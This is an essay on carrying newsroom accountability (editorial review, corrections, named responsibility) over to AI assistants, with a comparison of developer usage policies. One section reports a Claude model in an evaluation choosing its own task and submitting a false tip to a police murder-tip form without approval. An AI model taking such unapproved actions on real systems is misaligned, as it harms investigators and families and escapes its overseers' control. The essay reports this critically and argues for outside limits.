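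Anthropic once listed journalism among the uses that called for human review, but it never required review of all journalism. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required a professional's review and disclosure of AI use only when a business gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. In 2024 Anthropic added "Media or professional journalistic content" to its high-risk uses, meaning automatically generated text that a business publishes. It required review only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affect individuals, and strongly encouraged it for anything else. A column recommending shares might have needed a professional's review, but a report of a criminal conviction would not have.

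Anthropic's current usage policy no longer lists journalism as a high-risk area. The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on a website that tracks companies' terms. The eleven high-risk areas include medical advice, credit, hiring and housing. In these areas, a qualified person with authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches the person it concerns, who must also be told that AI helped produce it. General information is exempt, so CNET's finance explainers would not need this review today.

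A newspaper could therefore publish Claude's court reports without anyone reading them first and not break the rules on high-risk uses. It might still break Anthropic's ban on spreading misleading information about a person. Another general rule bans submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", which seems to cover a freelancer who sends a Claude draft to a newspaper that prohibits AI.

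OpenAI also has no rule specifically for journalism. It forbids using its services for defamation and requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and law enforcement. Google's policy of December 2024 had a similar rule for automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights. All three companies focus more on decisions about people than on published statements about them. There is some reason for this, because newspapers usually have editors already and a refused mortgage takes effect at once. But a false report of a conviction can deprive Vale of as much work as a bad credit score can.

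A developer would find it hard to enforce a rule on editing. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how people use its products and can warn users or slow or end their access. This can work when the forbidden material appears in the conversation, as with a request for malware. But editing happens outside the conversation, so the developer sees the same prompt and draft whether an editor then spends twenty minutes on the draft or none.

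| Limit | Who enforces it | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's ban on certain content | The developer | Monitoring of prompts and answers |
| Developer's demand for human review | The developer | A complaint or a press report, usually after harm |
| Newspaper's rule that an editor must approve each text | The newspaper | Its publishing records, or an error |
| Publishing software that holds back unapproved text | The newspaper's own system | The text does not appear |
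| Union contract, as at Politico | The union and an arbitrator | Employees notice |
| EU labelling rule | National authorities | A complaint or an inspection |

The newspaper is in the best position to require a check because it can make publication impossible without one. Even then, the software can only record that an editor clicked "approve", not whether the editor checked anything. A developer could help by periodically asking large publishing customers for their approval records.

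With a general assistant, the only possible checks are the developer's software and the user's own judgment.

### Correcting an answer that only one person saw

The EU's labelling rule for published text does not cover a news summary that an assistant shows to one user, and a correction printed elsewhere would not reach that user. To do what a newspaper's correction does, developers would have to repair the system, tell the people who received the error and keep a public record.

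Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate answers by email or with a thumbs-down button. This helps only if the user recognizes the error. The customer who asked a chatbot about Vale and read that Vale was a thief had no reason to report the answer.

Once somebody has reported an error, the repair depends on where it came from. If the assistant found the false claim on a web page, the page's owner can correct it, and later answers should improve. If the model made it up, the developer has to change the model or the software around it, then ask the question again many times, because answers vary. Suppose that after a repair the assistant still calls Vale a thief in one answer out of ten. The chance that ten test questions all bring correct answers is

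0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

so a developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude about a third of the time that the repair had worked. With thirty questions, the chance falls to 4 percent. The developer should also vary the wording, since a customer may ask whether Vale is trustworthy and never mention crime.

Telling earlier users about an error is harder without invading their privacy. Software could search stored conversations for the false claim and add a notice to each one that contains it, without any employee reading them. It would miss conversations that users had deleted and would sometimes flag the wrong ones. This would be worth doing for an invented criminal conviction or a wrong dose of medicine that someone may still be taking, but a developer need not do it for a film's release date.

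ConductAtlas provides a small example of a public record. It publishes model-written summaries of companies' policies and labels them "not read by a person". It records withdrawals of published clauses in a correction log, and its page on Anthropic's policy includes a notice that this has happened there.

A log of private answers could do harm if it named people. An entry saying that an assistant had falsely called Martin Vale a thief would spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. The developer could leave out the name and publish the type of error, its cause, the date of the repair and the number of answers affected, then give Vale the details privately. AI companies have begun to publish reports on their systems' unexpected behavior, but each company chooses what to include. A regular log would be harder to edit selectively, especially if outside auditors could compare it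 with the complaints the company received.

### Naming who answers

When a business builds a product on another company's AI model, the easiest newsroom practice to apply is naming a responsible party. Developers already do this in their contracts. For high-risk advice, Anthropic makes the qualified person who reviews the output responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, its contract for schools, require the customer to decide where human review is appropriate and to tell users to check factual claims independently before relying on them.

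These contracts cover the developer and its customer, and Vale is neither. He needs a published contact who can look into an answer and have it corrected, even if he has never used the product. The contact also has to accept complaints in whatever form they arrive, because in the Munich case Google turned away the publisher's first complaint after the publisher's lawyers sent it to the wrong address.

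When people use a general assistant directly, only the developer can fill this role. Courts are still deciding how far developers are liable, but a developer can correct errors and explain them publicly without admitting liability, as newspapers do. It can also show more clearly who is behind each claim. Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained that AI companies make "bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences" when they come between newsrooms and the public. Naming the newspaper and reporter beside each claim would restore some of that information, provided the cited article contained the claim.

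### When the system can submit text as well as write it

In a newsroom, writing a text and publishing it are separate steps, and an editor can intervene between them. An AI agent, which can operate websites and other software, may do both.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

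The words would have been harmless as a draft, but they did damage because the model sent them to the police. Nothing in the task's scope prevented this. The model could use any page that came up as input, choose its own task, and submit a form without anyone's approval. AP's earnings software could also make mistakes, but it had no way to send a story to the police.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, 81 days after its model submitted it. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported that the police complained about waiting months to be told. In a statement, they pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families and called on technology companies to stop their systems "from submitting false information to law enforcement". The criticism is fair even though the tip did no direct harm, because detectives could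 have spent those eleven weeks pursuing it if it had not landed in spam.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of incident, including the submission of a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations in the report, partly at their request. Errors in private answers are rarely corrected by notifying each recipient, but doing so was simple here because Anthropic knew where the forms had gone.

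Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for software developers, adds that the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring. Anthropic thought some failures might not have happened if the instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. But it noted that people give models vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and software that screens what the model does.

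Cutting off an agent's internet access is the most dependable of these measures because it works whatever the model does. But it is too restrictive for ordinary use, since the agent couldn't book a train ticket. A narrower version would state which sites the agent may open, what it may do there, and which actions need approval from a person who sees exactly what will be sent and to whom. Software outside the model would enforce these limits, for instance with a browser in which the "submit" button works only on approved sites.

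Anthropic already has a similar rule for customers who connect its models to equipment that could injure people. Limits on speed, force or dose must be "enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". A false report to the police doesn't injure anyone directly, but it can send officers to an innocent person's door, so the same precaution seems justified.

OpenAI has widened its rule in this direction. The late 2025 version of its *Usage policies* required human review before anyone automated high-stakes "decisions". The November 2026 version covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions" and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or safety. A tip to the police is a submission, though not clearly a decision, and the policies list law enforcement as a sensitive area.

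Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. In July, Anthropic was both the user and the developer, so it was clearly responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a small business's agent files a false complaint about a competitor. The business should answer to the competitor because it put the agent to work. Whether it can blame the developer should depend on what it told the agent to do. A business that told its agent to draft complaints but never send them has a much better case against the developer than one that let its agent send them without restriction.

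### What the limits would cost

People value a general assistant largely because it can help with tasks nobody foresaw. The same person can ask it to explain a letter from the tax office, plan a holiday and find the fault in a spreadsheet. If developers could allow only the tasks they had tested, most of these uses would disappear, including many in which a mistake wastes only a minute of the user's time. This is a strong argument against applying the whole rule to developers.

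The argument against limits is much weaker when deployers set them. The website that lists local tradespeople needs a chatbot that can discuss prices, services and opening hours, and it loses almost nothing if the chatbot refuses to discuss anyone's criminal record. The website also knows its customers, can test the chatbot on its own listings and will receive the complaints. Not every deployer will use these advantages. Politico, for example, released Report-Builder without an editor's check, so developers still need some minimum rules.

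Developers of general assistants could limit the types of claim an assistant makes without limiting the tasks it performs. One model is Anthropic's policy, which lets a company use AI to approve an insurance claim without human review, where the law permits, because the decision is wholly favorable to the customer, but requires a person to review a refusal. An assistant could likewise say freely that Vale fits bathrooms, but say that he has a conviction only when it can cite a source for it. The distinction is imperfect because favorable falsehoods can also hurt people. A customer wrongly told that Vale is qualified to install gas boilers may be in more danger than one told that he is a thief.

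Better models will make some limits obsolete. OpenAI's ban on tweet generators now seems outdated, and AP has dropped its ban on using language models for anything it publishes. If a limit exists only because of a high error rate, a company should drop it once its own tests show that the rate has fallen far enough. But greater accuracy does not remove the need for limits on what an agent may send. Claude's false tip did not result from missing facts about the murder, and even a model that knew every detail of the case should not have filled out the form as part of an exercise.

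Users could do some of the checking, since they know why they asked and can often judge the answer. This works well when someone asks for a shorter version of their own letter, but badly for questions of fact, because people mostly ask those when they don't know the answer. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even those who do may not find the claim there, given how often the EBU's journalists found faulty sourcing. One in five Britons use AI to access news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

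Users also have little reason to check what a system tells them about other people. An editor checks whether Vale was convicted because the newspaper will have to answer to him if the claim is false, while a customer who reads that he is a thief can call another plumber.
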